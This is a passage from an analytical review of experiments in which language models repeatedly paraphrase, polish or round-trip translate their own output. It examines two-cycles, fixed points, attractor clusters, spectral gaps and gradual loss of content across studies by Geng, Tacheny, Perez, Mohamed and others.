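The conversing models also had memory, unlike a model in a paraphrase chain. They received recent turns and retrieved older ones, so they could reuse phrases from earlier in the conversation. Kong and colleagues found signs of this when they ran the transcripts through a Llama model. Some of its attention heads, components that draw on earlier parts of the input, promoted continuations that had already appeared. Movement also slowed in a similar way when a single model talked to itself, but that model kept its memory too.

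Some recent methods for making output more diverse address repetition within a text or a conversation. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) addresses loops and gradual loss of diversity in text that a model writes token by token. As one of their thirteen interventions, Kong and colleagues adapted avoidance decoding, a 2025 method for writing varied branches of a story. The adaptation increased the vocabulary of the conversations but did not reliably widen their range of meaning.

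A method that checks only the current output for repetition may find nothing to correct in a two-cycle, because neither text needs to contain any. A method that compared each output with those from the last few rounds could rule out short cycles but still allow longer ones. Comparing it with the outputs of all earlier rounds could prevent exact repeats altogether, but the model would eventually have to make either tiny changes in wording or changes in meaning.

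## Sentences rephrased for up to 500 rounds

Wang and colleagues followed chains for 15 rounds, too few to show whether a sampled chain ever stops producing new wording. In a paper released in March 2026 and later revised, Geng and colleagues followed chains for 50 rounds and, with one model, for 500.

The 450 starting sentences came in equal numbers from collections of book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles. Four models paraphrased them: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Mistral-7B. Each model ran with greedy decoding and, separately, with sampling at temperature 0.7. The prompt was to rephrase the sentence while keeping all of its original meaning and context, and each output had to be a single sentence.

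Two outputs counted as the same only if every character matched. This test is much stricter than the two-step similarity score (τ), which is high whenever texts two rounds apart share most of their wording.

### Transition probabilities and the first repeat

An invented three-sentence example shows what the strict test can detect in a random chain. The chain starts with sentence A, which a person wrote, and B and C are paraphrases of it. The table gives the probability that one rewriting step turns the sentence on the left into the sentence at the top.

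| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

No step leads back to A, so a chain that starts at A leaves and never returns. B and C form a recurrent class, because each can lead to the other and neither can lead outside the pair.

The first repeat is the first round whose text matches an earlier one. A chain that starts at A goes to B or C in round 1. In round 2 it either stays there, which is a repeat, or moves to the remaining sentence. The chance of a repeat in round 2 is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 13%. Otherwise the first repeat comes in round 3, because all three sentences have already appeared.

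Under sampling, the first repeat does not determine the rest of the chain. For example, a chain that goes A, B, B can still produce C. The number of distinct sentences over the whole run is therefore more informative than the first repeat, and it is the main measure Geng and colleagues report.

Whether a real model has small recurrent classes depends on the sampling settings. Temperature sampling gives every token a nonzero probability. Without a cutoff, almost any sentence could in principle turn into any other, so nearly all sentences would belong to one recurrent class. Geng and colleagues used a top-p cutoff of 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens and allows small classes to exist. If the most likely token has a probability of at least 90% at every position, the cutoff removes all the others, and sampling gives the same output as greedy decoding.

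The paper also proves that applying the same rewriting step to two batches of chains, started from different sets of texts, never increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. This divergence measures how much the batches differ in their distribution over texts. The proof does not show that all chains meet, because the divergence need not decrease. If the model copied its input, for example, the divergence would stay the same. Chains in separate recurrent classes also never meet.

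### Fifty rounds

The greedy chains settled within a few steps. The sampled chains took longer to repeat and produced many more distinct sentences in all three collections, though the numbers varied widely between models.

In the sampled chain that Qwen produced from "We begin with a prologue.", the sentence has "begin" in every even-numbered round and "start" in every odd-numbered round that Geng and colleagues print, up to round 50. If Qwen had returned its input unchanged even once, the order would have been reversed in all later rounds, unless a second repetition restored it. Qwen's sampling therefore appears to have been effectively deterministic for this sentence.

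Llama's sampled chain kept adding material that was not in the original sentence. Its first output, "The narrative commences with a prologue.", was still a plain paraphrase. By round 2 the prologue "sets the scene", and by round 5 it also prepares for later events. By round 30 it provides "a solid foundation", and by round 40 the events unfold in a "logical and cohesive manner".

The prompt may have contributed to the growth, because the model was instructed not to lose any meaning or context but was not forbidden to add anything. Each call contains only the latest text, so the model cannot distinguish a phrase added in the previous round from original content. Removing that phrase would violate the instruction, so a chain can lengthen more easily than it can shorten. Geng and colleagues' comparison with a bare "Rephrase the following text" does not test this, because it covers only the number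 of distinct sentences.

Changes in content can also build up with newer models. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), distortions in how certain the text sounded accumulated as a Claude 4.5 model and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano repeatedly rewrote their own output.

Longer starting sentences usually led to more distinct paraphrases. The correlation between a sentence's length and its number of distinct paraphrases was positive in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, collection and decoding method that Geng and colleagues analyzed. It was highest, at 0.64, when GPT-4o-mini sampled paraphrases of the book summaries. In that setting, each extra word in the starting sentence was associated with about one more distinct paraphrase over 50 rounds. For film scripts the correlations were weak, ranging from −0.17 to 0.23.

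Some of this pattern could come from the exact-match test. If each word independently has a 95% chance of matching an earlier version, the whole sentence matches about 60% of the time when it has ten words and about 21% when it has thirty. The longer sentence would then have more distinct versions even though its words are equally stable.

### Five hundred rounds

Geng and colleagues then ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds with the same sampling settings, again from 150 sentences per collection.

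| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sentences after 50 rounds (mean) | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Distinct sentences after 500 rounds (mean) | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Distinct sentences after 500 rounds (median) | 90.0 | 71.5 | 125.0 |
| Chains with a new sentence in the last 50 rounds | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| Chains with at most three sentences in the last 50 rounds | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |

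New sentences became rarer but kept appearing. For scripts and book summaries, about half of the outputs in the first 50 rounds were new, compared with about 18% in the remaining 450. For news, the share fell from about 61% to 29%. The medians after 500 rounds are well below the means, so a minority of chains with many different sentences raises the means.

About 67% of chains counted as still producing new sentences, but a chain needed only one new sentence in the last 50 rounds to qualify. Most chains had therefore not settled into a fixed set of sentences, though many could have been repeating old ones nearly all the time. If every chain had the same chance of producing a new sentence in each round, a chance of 2.2% would be enough for 67% to qualify.

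Only 36 of the 450 chains (8%) used three or fewer distinct sentences in the last 50 rounds, so only these could have been at a fixed point or in an exact two-cycle. At least another 19% to 25% of chains, depending on the collection, produced no new sentences but moved among four or more old ones.

Five hundred rounds are not enough to tell whether the remaining chains would eventually settle. A chain that is still producing new sentences may later enter a small recurrent class, or it may already be in a very large one.

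### Paragraphs and alternating prompts

Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 450 paragraphs for 50 rounds. Single sentences recurred far more often than whole paragraphs. For each paragraph, they divided the number of distinct sentences in the whole run by the number of sentences in the original. This gave an average of 26.7 versions of each original sentence for book summaries, 19.7 for scripts and 24.2 for news. Chains that started from a single sentence had about as many versions.

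A paragraph can therefore repeat less often than a single sentence, even if each of its sentences repeats as often as one paraphrased alone. If each sentence in a five-sentence paragraph has an independent 50% chance of matching its version from two rounds earlier, the whole paragraph matches only about 3% of the time.

Some sentences hardly changed. Among the book summaries, "Hooray for best friends!" and "I don't think so." each appeared 50 times in 50 rounds, and "Sue now has two children and is expecting a third." appeared 46 times. A sentence in a strict two-cycle, alternating with one other version, would appear only 25 times. The ten most frequent sentences all appeared at least 31 times, so the model must sometimes have returned them unchanged in consecutive rounds, as it always would with a fixed point. This does not show that fixed points are more common than two-cycles, because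 sentences that alternated perfectly would appear too rarely to be among the ten.

Sentences also repeated exactly when the prompts alternated. Geng and colleagues point out that the sentence and the current prompt together still form a chain with fixed transition probabilities. If two prompts strictly alternate, a two-cycle between A and B only requires the first prompt to turn A into B and the second to turn B into A. If the experimenter chose between them at random, each prompt would have to do both. Strict alternation is therefore a mild test of whether a two-cycle persists when the prompt changes. Alternating between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a similar mixture of new and repeated sentences.

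### Transition probabilities fitted to the long chains

The 500-round chains produced many sentences, but a few sentences made up most of the rounds. Geng and colleagues used this repetition to estimate transition probabilities for each chain. They kept the sentences that appeared at least five times in the first half of the chain, typically ten or eleven, as separate states and combined all the others into a single state called the tail. They fitted the probabilities to the first half and tested them on the second. Under the fitted probabilities, the tail accounted for 26% to 38% of rounds in the long run.

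The researchers excluded 32 of the 450 chains because they had fewer than three frequent sentences. This rule would remove both a chain that alternated between two sentences and one that almost never repeated a sentence.

A chain's stationary distribution is the share of rounds it spends at each sentence in the long run. In the three-sentence example, the chain spends 8/17 of its rounds, or 47%, at B, 53% at C and none at A. The average number of rounds between visits to a sentence is one divided by its share (Kac's formula), so this chain returns to B about every 2.1 rounds.

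For the real chains, the return times predicted from the first half partly matched those observed in the second half, with correlations on a logarithmic scale of 0.53 for news, 0.65 for scripts and 0.73 for book summaries. The stationary distribution was less successful at predicting how often each sentence appeared in the second half. Its error was between 0.31 and 0.41, where 0.31 means that 31% of the probability is on the wrong sentences. Reusing the frequencies from the first half gave a smaller error, between 0.25 and 0.33.

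These comparisons provide little information about the transitions themselves. Except at its two ends, a chain leaves a sentence as often as it arrives there. If the transition probabilities come from plain counts of one chain, their stationary distribution is therefore almost identical to the sentence frequencies in that chain, and both methods should give nearly the same prediction. They differ here because Geng and colleagues added half a count to every possible transition so that none would have a probability of zero. This smoothing is probably why the stationary distribution has the larger error.

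The return times have the same limitation. Sentences that are common in the first half tend to be common in the second, and common sentences come back sooner. The correlation could therefore be high even if the current sentence had no influence on the next one. A more direct test would predict each sentence in the second half from the one before it and compare this with a prediction based on frequencies alone. In the three-sentence example, knowing that the chain is at B raises the probability that C comes next from 53% to 90%.

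### Whether the spectral gaps are narrow

Geng and colleagues conclude that the chains had not reached a stationary regime after 500 rounds, partly because the fitted chains had narrow spectral gaps, between 0.30 and 0.41. The spectral gap measures how fast the probabilities in a random chain approach the stationary distribution.

If the chain in the three-sentence example starts at B, its probability of being at B in the next three rounds is 10%, 73% and 29%, and it gradually approaches 47%. Each round multiplies the difference from 47% by −0.7, which is an eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. Every such table also has an eigenvalue of 1. A larger table has several others, and the largest of these in absolute value determines how quickly the differences disappear. The spectral gap is one minus that absolute value, which is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 in this example. In a perfect two-cycle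 the multiplier is −1, so the gap is zero and the alternation never fades.

With a gap of 0.30, less than 3% of the initial difference remains after ten of the 500 rounds. For more than a third to remain at the end of the run, the gap would have to be about 0.002. Taken at face value, the reported gaps suggest that the fitted chains settle into their long-run frequencies quickly, though Geng and colleagues read them the opposite way.

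However, the smoothing also widens the gaps. In a typical script chain, each of the eleven frequent sentences appeared about 17 times in the first half. The smoothing adds half a count for each of twelve possible next states, which gives each sentence six artificial transitions, about a quarter of its total. If the visits were spread evenly, a chain that alternated perfectly would have a fitted gap of about 0.26, not far below the reported 0.32. Removing this effect would reduce the script gap to roughly 0.08. This estimate is rough because the smoothing affects common sentences less than rare ones. But even a gap of 0.08 would leave only about 2% of the initial difference after 50 rounds.

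The fitted chains can also miss slow changes. If a chain drifts through hundreds of sentences that each appear once, the fit shows only that it stayed in the tail. So the conclusion that the chains had not settled could be correct, even though the spectral gaps do not support it.

The new sentences in the last 50 rounds are stronger evidence for it than the difference in frequencies between the two halves, because some of that difference is due to chance. For a dozen equally likely sentences, two sets of 250 independent draws would differ by about 0.12 on average, and the difference could be larger if the same sentences tended to come in runs.

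### Alternation without exact repeats

Wang and colleagues found strong alternation in GPT-4o-mini, while Geng and colleagues found that the same model could produce new sentences for hundreds of rounds. Both findings can be true because a text can closely resemble the one from two rounds earlier without matching it exactly.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the United States Senate. Round 7 has "a majority of 51 senators" and round 9 has "a simple majority of 51 senators". The two texts are otherwise identical, with a normalised edit distance of about 0.06. Round 9 is almost a repeat by edit distance, but it still counts as a distinct sentence.

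Small differences like this can add up to a lot of variety. Suppose a sentence has ten places where the model can use either of two synonyms, and in each round it switches each word with a probability of 95%. A word then matches the one from two rounds earlier about 90% of the time, since two switches cancel out, but all ten words match only 37% of the time. Each word still alternates in most rounds, yet there are 1,024 possible sentences, more than the chain could use in 500 rounds.

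In this example, the pair of texts that the chain alternates between also changes gradually. After 50 rounds, it has almost no link to the original pair. A 15-round experiment would show the alternation clearly but could miss the gradual change.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) found a similar result for computer programs in *Mutation Without Variation*. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite repeatedly modify short programs for 300 steps. They counted the different programs and the different "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as whether it turns left or right. With one prompt, the chains produced an average of 52 different programs but only 1.7 skeletons, so most of the new programs were variations on a structure that had already appeared.

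The paraphrasing experiments also differ partly because Geng and colleagues drew one candidate per round instead of keeping the most probable of ten, which should make their chains alternate less closely.

It is unclear whether the 500-round chains alternate. Geng and colleagues compare each text in these chains with the previous one or the original, but not with the text from two rounds earlier. They have released their data and code, so another researcher could calculate τ for successive stretches of the chains. If τ stayed high while the number of distinct sentences grew, and neighbouring texts differed clearly more than texts two rounds apart, the chains would be alternating between pairs of texts that change over time.

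### Tests on newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of either paraphrasing experiment on that year's frontier models. Geng and colleagues report results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the newest model they name, only when it alternates with GPT-4o-mini.

The closest test is the self-refinement experiment in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, in which GPT-5.5 revised 50 scientific abstracts for ten rounds. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts were unchanged in at least one round, but only 56% were unchanged in the last. At least 19 abstracts therefore stopped changing and then started again, so with sampling, one unchanged round is not enough to show that a text has reached a fixed point.

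The same thing happened at temperature 0 with four of the 50 abstracts, which changed again in the last round. A strictly deterministic chain could not do this, so small numerical differences between calls are a likely explanation.

These results do not show how GPT-5.5 would behave in a paraphrase chain, where every prompt calls for new wording. Its instructions here were to leave sentences alone if they were already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing, so returning the text unchanged was often the correct response.

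The program experiment by Gurkan and colleagues required a change at every step, but the changes did not have to preserve what the program did. Across 50 prompts and three starting programs, 71% of the Gemini chains produced fewer than 100 different programs in 300 steps. A conventional method that replaced random parts of a program produced about 270, so the repetition was not due to a shortage of possible programs. One of the chains they show settled into alternating between two programs for most of its length.

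The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Asking for "a small mutation" gave an average of 52 programs, while asking for "exploratory modifications" gave 269. Geng and colleagues found that the prompt had only a small effect, but they compared two prompts that asked for much the same thing.

The number of different programs also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 301, counting the starting program. Gurkan and colleagues tested two models with and without reasoning, and both produced more variety with it. They ran each model only once per prompt, so the exact ranking of models is uncertain, but the range is wide enough that results from GPT-4o-mini may not carry over to newer models.

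## A rewriting prompt and a negation prompt compared

Wang et al. and Geng et al. detected repetition by comparing characters. Another approach is to compare sentence embeddings, which should change little when a model only swaps synonyms. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) used embeddings to follow two chains with very different instructions.

Both chains started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." and ran for 50 rounds on deepseek-r1:8b, a small open model from DeepSeek, at temperature 0.8. One prompt asked for a "slightly more natural and fluent" sentence with exactly the same meaning. The other asked the model to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea "completely in an abstract way". By round 3, the rewriting chain was still about music bridging cultural divides,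 while the negation chain had moved to the claim that coherent thought is an illusion.

### From embeddings to clusters

The usual way to compare two embeddings is by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A cosine is hard to interpret on its own because embedding models use the scale differently. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared cosines from six embedding models with human ratings of sentence similarity from 0 to 1. Sentence pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another.

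Calibration translates each cosine into a typical human rating, using pairs that people have rated. For the music chains, Tacheny used isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as the cosine rises. A calibrated similarity of 0.8 should mean that people would rate the pair at about 0.8, but this depends on what the raters were asked. On two datasets where people judged how related two sentences were, the calibrated scores were too low.

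Tacheny argues that the conclusions about the music chains do not depend on calibration, because the staircase never reverses the order of two pairs by similarity. This is largely right for a single embedding model, since a cutoff on the calibrated scale corresponds to some cutoff on the raw cosine. But a different embedding model could give different clusters. In the calibration study, any two models differed on which of two sentence pairs was more similar in 8% to 15% of cases.

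To find clusters, a program reads the chain in order and tries to add each text to the current cluster. The text must have a calibrated similarity of at least 0.8 to the text before it, and the cluster's dispersion must stay below a limit when the text is added. Dispersion is one minus the similarity between the cluster's centre and the member least similar to it, where the centre is the average of the cluster's embeddings, rescaled to length 1. A text that fails either test is an outlier, and a third failure in a row closes the cluster. Tacheny tried dispersion limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

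Tacheny calls the centre of a cluster its "attractor". This is a much looser notion than a text or cycle that a chain repeats. The centre is an average of vectors, so it may not correspond to any sentence, and a chain can stay near it for 50 rounds without repeating a sentence. Every cluster also has a centre by definition, whether or not chains from other starting texts would move towards it.

### What the measurements show

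| | Rewriting prompt | Negation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the previous text | above 0.85 | below 0.5 |
| Similarity to the starting sentence | about 0.75 | below 0.2 |
| Clusters at limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 5, 2 and 1 | none |

Tacheny concludes that the rewriting chain contracts towards a stable region and the negation chain explores without settling. The rewriting chain clearly stayed within a limited range of meanings, but the evidence that it narrowed is weak. With a limit of 0.2, dispersion fell from 0.18 in the first cluster to 0.15 in the second. With a limit of 0.1, the five clusters had dispersions of 0.06, 0.04, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.08, so the last two were looser than the first. Even at the widest limit, which produced a single cluster, 13 of the 51 texts were outliers.

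In mathematics, a contraction brings any two points closer together at every step. Testing for one would require at least two chains that start from different wordings, to see whether they approach each other. The sentences in a single chain can all be similar because the model follows the instruction to preserve meaning. If fifty people each paraphrased the music sentence once, their paraphrases might well form a cluster, whatever order they were listed in, although none was derived from another. Such a list would be a useful baseline.

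The introduction of emotions seems to separate the two clusters found at a limit of 0.2. The first cluster runs from round 0 to round 18 and the second from round 21 to round 50. Emotions first appear in round 20, and every sentence from round 24 onwards mentions them. By round 50 the sentence had grown from 11 words to 27, credited music with "a profound, shared emotional experience", and replaced the original "generations" with "time zones". The chain therefore stabilised around a claim that the starting sentence did not make. Llama's sentence about the prologue similarly kept gaining material.

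### Alternations that the cluster rule misses

Tacheny defines an oscillating chain as one that keeps moving among a finite set of clusters, and reports that neither chain did this. But the cluster rule cannot detect a two-cycle, in which a chain alternates between two texts, A and B. If A and B have a similarity of at least 0.8, they normally fall into one cluster, and the chain counts as contracting. If their similarity is lower, no text is similar enough to the one before it to form a cluster, and the chain counts as exploring. The rule can detect an oscillation only if the chain spends several rounds in one region before moving to the next.

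Tacheny's appendix prints the texts of both chains, and both alternate. In the rewriting chain, the phrase about music bridging cultural divides appears in every odd-numbered round from 3 to 13, and the phrase about music transcending cultural boundaries appears in every even-numbered one. The pattern breaks at round 14 and returns from round 18 to round 24, with the bridging phrase in the even rounds. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so embeddings barely distinguish them. A test for exact repeats would also miss the alternation, because no printed sentence appears twice. The edit distance that Wang and colleagues used to find two-cycles in wording does distinguish the phrases.

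The negation chain alternates even more regularly. From round 20 to round 50, every even-numbered sentence presents reality or truth as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one presents it as fixed, objective or ordered. This is unsurprising, because negating a negation leads back towards the original claim. Some sentences nearly recur. Round 14 is "Reality is a unified, objective truth that exists independently of human perception", and round 35 differs only in calling reality "an objective, unchanging truth".

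The low similarity to the starting sentence does not show that this chain was still exploring either. Its sentences were no longer about music by round 3, and from round 7 onwards they were almost entirely about whether reality, truth or meaning is objective. A chain that changed the subject once and then stayed with the new one would also score below 0.2 for the rest of the run. A better test for the alternation between opposites would be to compare each embedding with the one from two rounds earlier, as τ does with edit distance.

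The wording of the rewriting prompt could also make two-cycles less likely, because a request for more fluency, unlike a request to paraphrase, lets the model return a sentence unchanged. This may explain some differences between experiments, but the model did not return sentences unchanged in this one, since any two consecutive sentences Tacheny prints are different. The prompt asked for an improvement "at each step", which may have encouraged the model to keep making changes.

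When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini repeatedly polish paragraphs, τ was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing. The higher score could reflect either fixed points or stronger two-cycles.

### Whether the prompt determines the outcome

Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls how a chain behaves. The experiment used only one model, so it cannot support the claim about the model. It also used one starting sentence and one run per prompt, so it gives no estimate of how much the results vary between sentences or runs.

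The difference between the two prompts is too large to be an accident of sampling. A model that negates its input should rarely produce something people would rate as 0.85 similar to it. The step-to-step similarities are therefore mostly evidence that the model followed its instructions, and we can learn little from them about what happens to a chain in the long run.

It is also unclear which part of the negation prompt caused the subject to change from music to the nature of reality. The prompt included requests for a summary, a negation and an abstract style, and the request for abstraction alone could have caused the change. Running the same prompt without the words "in an abstract way" would test this.

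The program experiment by Gurkan and colleagues, in which the prompt had a large effect, is better evidence because they ran 30 chains for each of four prompts from the same starting program, and repeated runs of the same prompt gave similar results. However, some prompts that seemed to ask for much the same thing produced very different amounts of variety.

Of the seven models tested, those that repeated themselves most under one prompt generally did so under the others too. Ko and Geiping (2026) found similar evidence in conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, they had seven models debate 20 controversial topics and found that a model debating itself settled into behaviour characteristic of that model.

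### Open-ended and constrained instructions

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, compared instructions on a larger scale. They had six models rephrase a text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. For each task, each model ran five chains of 50 rounds from each of 20 starting texts, for a total of 1,800 chains.

GPT-3.5 rephrased an angry message in which a Vietnam veteran ends a friendship. After 50 rephrasings, the message still ended the friendship, but politely. Instructions to take inspiration from the text led instead to general advice about authentic relationships, and instructions to continue it led to a farewell to a dead friend.

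Perez and colleagues did not look for repeated wording. They scored each text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and asked how far the score at the end of a chain still depended on the score at the start. For each combination of model, task and property, they fitted a straight line through the chains:

final score = I + s × initial score.

A slope s of 1 means that differences between the starting texts remain in full, while a slope of 0 means that the starting score doesn't help predict the final one. The researchers define the attractor's strength as 1 − s and its position as I/(1 − s), the score that the line maps to itself.

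For example, suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The strength is then 0.6 and the position is 0.5. The line predicts that a text starting at −0.5 will reach 0.1 after 50 rounds. Applying the line again gives 0.34 after 100 rounds and about 0.44 after 150, so the score approaches 0.5.

Attraction was weakest for rephrasing, stronger for taking inspiration, and strongest for continuing, and all three pairwise differences were clearly above zero. Averaged over the models and properties, attraction was 0.22 to 0.42 stronger for continuing than for rephrasing (95% credible interval).

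These tasks differ in more than how much freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on the inspiration task alone, varying only the size of the change they asked for, from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction became stronger as the requested change grew, for every property except length. They suggest that "radical" refers mainly to content, so asking for a radical change gives the model no more freedom over length than asking for a very minor one.

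The slope measures how strongly a chain's final score depends on its starting score, which is slightly different from whether chains converge on one value. If every chain ended at a random score unrelated to its starting score, the slope would be near 0 and the strength near 1, even though the chains ended far apart. This is not a concern for toxicity, because the final scores formed a narrow peak near zero. For positivity, the two Llama models' final scores had two separate peaks, so a single fitted position could lie between them, where few chains end.

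Tacheny examined whether the texts within one chain stayed close together, while Perez and colleagues examined whether chains from different texts became alike. An instruction to preserve meaning helps keep the texts of one chain close, but it works against different chains becoming alike. The results are therefore compatible, even though Tacheny's chains appeared to settle under the tightly constrained prompt and Perez and colleagues found the weakest attraction under constrained instructions.

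The negation chain might even show strong attraction by the second measure, because it quickly lost its connection to music. If the same prompt also turned sentences about football or tax law into claims about whether reality is fixed or fluid, the starting text would hardly matter. Tacheny used only one starting sentence, so we can't tell whether this would happen, but a few dozen more chains from other sentences would be enough to find out.

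## Round-trip translation and other reversible tasks

Wang and colleagues attribute the two-cycles partly to reversibility, meaning that the text from two rounds ago is always a valid paraphrase of the current one. If this is right, other reversible tasks should also produce cycles. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini perform four other tasks repeatedly on their 300 paragraphs and calculated the two-step similarity score (τ) for each task.

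| Task | What the prompts asked for | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | a paraphrase | 0.80 |
| Clarification | simpler language and shorter sentences, with the same meaning | 0.83 |
| Polishing | a polished version | 0.86 |
| Style switching | an informal version, then a formal one, and so on | 0.65 |
| Translation | Chinese, then English, and so on | 0.87 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reversible tasks in general lead to cycles. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because two of the tasks alternate by design and two others are not clearly reversible.

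### What a period of two means for each task

In the translation task, every other text is in Chinese, so no text can match the one before it. Wang and colleagues also set the distance between texts in different languages to 1, the maximum. Their matrix of differences would therefore show an alternating pattern even if each English version had little in common with the previous one.

It makes more sense to treat the trip there and back as one step. Let F be translation into Chinese, G translation back into English, and R(x) = G(F(x)) the round trip. If R returns an English text x unchanged, the chain alternates between x and its Chinese translation forever. A two-cycle of single translations therefore corresponds to a fixed point of R, and a τ of 0.87 means another round trip changed the text by about 13% on average. If R alternated between two English versions, the chain would repeat only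 every four translations, and the difference between the versions would lower τ even though the chain repeats.

If G always undid F exactly, every English text would be a fixed point, and no text would attract another. So if a chain changes the text before settling, the translation is not exactly reversible.

Style switching has the same design as translation, but its τ is the lowest of the five. This doesn't fit the reversibility argument well, since the model was explicitly told to change the style back, whereas in paraphrasing it was never told to reverse its changes. The likely reason is that many different texts can satisfy a request for a formal style. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) presents a benchmark of reversible edits that excludes instructions such as "improve the writing style" for this reason, since no instruction can specify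 how to get back to one particular text. Style switching may also rewrite more of the text at each step, which would lower τ by itself.

Polishing has no obvious inverse, because if B is a polished version of A, A should not also be a polished version of B. A model that ranked texts consistently and moved only to better ones could never return to an earlier text, and would stop when it reached one it could not improve. τ would then approach 1 without alternation. Clarification should work similarly, because a text with short, simple sentences leaves little to simplify. The high scores for these two tasks fit convergence on a preferred form better than reversibility.

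Wang and colleagues also report an alternating pattern for polishing, so the model may keep swapping equally polished words, but they give no figure for how much of the 0.86 this explains. They also tested no clearly irreversible task, such as repeated summarising. A summary that had shrunk to one sentence might stop changing as well, and its τ would be just as high.

### English to French and back

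Language Log's *Cyclic linguistic attractors?* (April 2026) gives an example of a text that stops changing under repeated round-trip translation. The blogger used Google Translate to put the first two sentences of a CNN story into French and back. In the original, President Trump had "fired" Pam Bondi as attorney general. After one round trip he had "dismissed" her "from her position", and after two he had "relieved" her "of her duties". The third round trip changed nothing.

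The wording stopped changing when it reached an English phrase and a French phrase that Google Translate turned into each other. It translated "relieved of her duties" as "a relevé de ses fonctions", which has nearly the same structure, and translated that back into the same English. The French translation of "fired" did not translate back to "fired". The new wording is more formal but keeps the main facts of who lost the job, who replaced her and that the replacement was temporary.

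The blogger points out that this test used one short news item, one language and one translation system. A reader also objected that news stories are unusually easy to translate because they consist largely of stock phrases with standard equivalents in many languages. The blogger became interested in the question after a student got a similar result with music. A fragment converted back and forth between genres such as baroque and pop stopped changing after a couple of steps.

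Geng and colleagues ran similar round trips with GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0.7. The sentence about the prologue came back unchanged, but one in which Elizabeth "reads through" Darcy's letter "with a mixture of emotions" did not. The first round trip put it in the past tense, dropped "through" and replaced "mixture" with "mix". The sentence then stayed the same until round 11, when "mixture" returned for two rounds before changing back to "mix".

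The French version also varied, but some of its changes did not show in the English. It usually had "a lu" for "read", but in rounds 11 and 19 it had "lut", another past tense of the same verb. English has only "read" for both, so in round 19 the French changed while the English stayed the same. A translation that merges different wordings in this way makes the round trip more stable, and here it did so without losing content. The first round trip did lose a little, since neither the present tense nor "through" returned in any version that Geng and colleagues print.

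Google Translate produced fewer distinct sentences than GPT-4o-mini in the same experiment. Geng and colleagues describe Google Translate as nearly deterministic, but they ran GPT-4o-mini with sampling, so the difference could come from the type of system or from the randomness. Running GPT-4o-mini with greedy decoding would have separated these two explanations.

### One hundred round trips

These examples lost little content, but they were short and went through French. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran 100 round trips on 450 passages of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and news articles. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with default decoding settings and compared six intermediate languages. They measured content by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the individual facts in each version against the original passage.

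The models lost few facts when translating through French, German and Dutch, and the most through Thai. On news articles, Llama's published rate of loss was 0.004 for French and 0.018 for Thai, and Mistral's rates were 0.007 and 0.038. These can't be average losses per round on a scale from 0 to 1, because losing 0.038 per round would reduce even a perfect score to zero in under 30 of the 100 rounds. The rates can still be compared with each other, and both models lost facts about four or five times as fast through Thai as through French.

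In a separate run, where each round trip passed through four languages, a published rate of 0.038 corresponded to a final score of 0.04, meaning almost every fact had been lost. By that rough standard, Llama lost about a tenth of the facts in the news articles when translating them through French and nearly half through Thai.

One of the Thai chains began with a story about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips with Llama, the story was still mostly right, though the load had become a single slab. By round 10, a bus had been fined $50,000 after a large rock fell from it. By round 50, the rock had hit the bus, which received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. By round 100, the victim was a small car. The number 50,000 appears in every version that Mohamed and colleagues print,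 but it changed from the value of the wrecked car to a fine, and then to a payment to the victim.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a language's similarity to English and its amount of training data both matter. Newer results point mainly to training data. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) translated 200 texts through chains of four languages and back to English. Another model scored the results for errors, and the pass mark was 80 out of 100. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model they tested, passed 93% of texts on a chain through Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Tagalog. It passed 78.5% and 40% on two chains that included languages with little training data, although one of these chains (Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani) uses only the Latin alphabet.

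Thai is therefore no longer a serious obstacle for a strong model, but most of the other models failed almost completely on the two hardest chains. Skorobogat and colleagues made only one round trip per text, so their results show how much a text can lose in a single step, but not whether it would settle after repeated trips.

### Rephrasing and temperature

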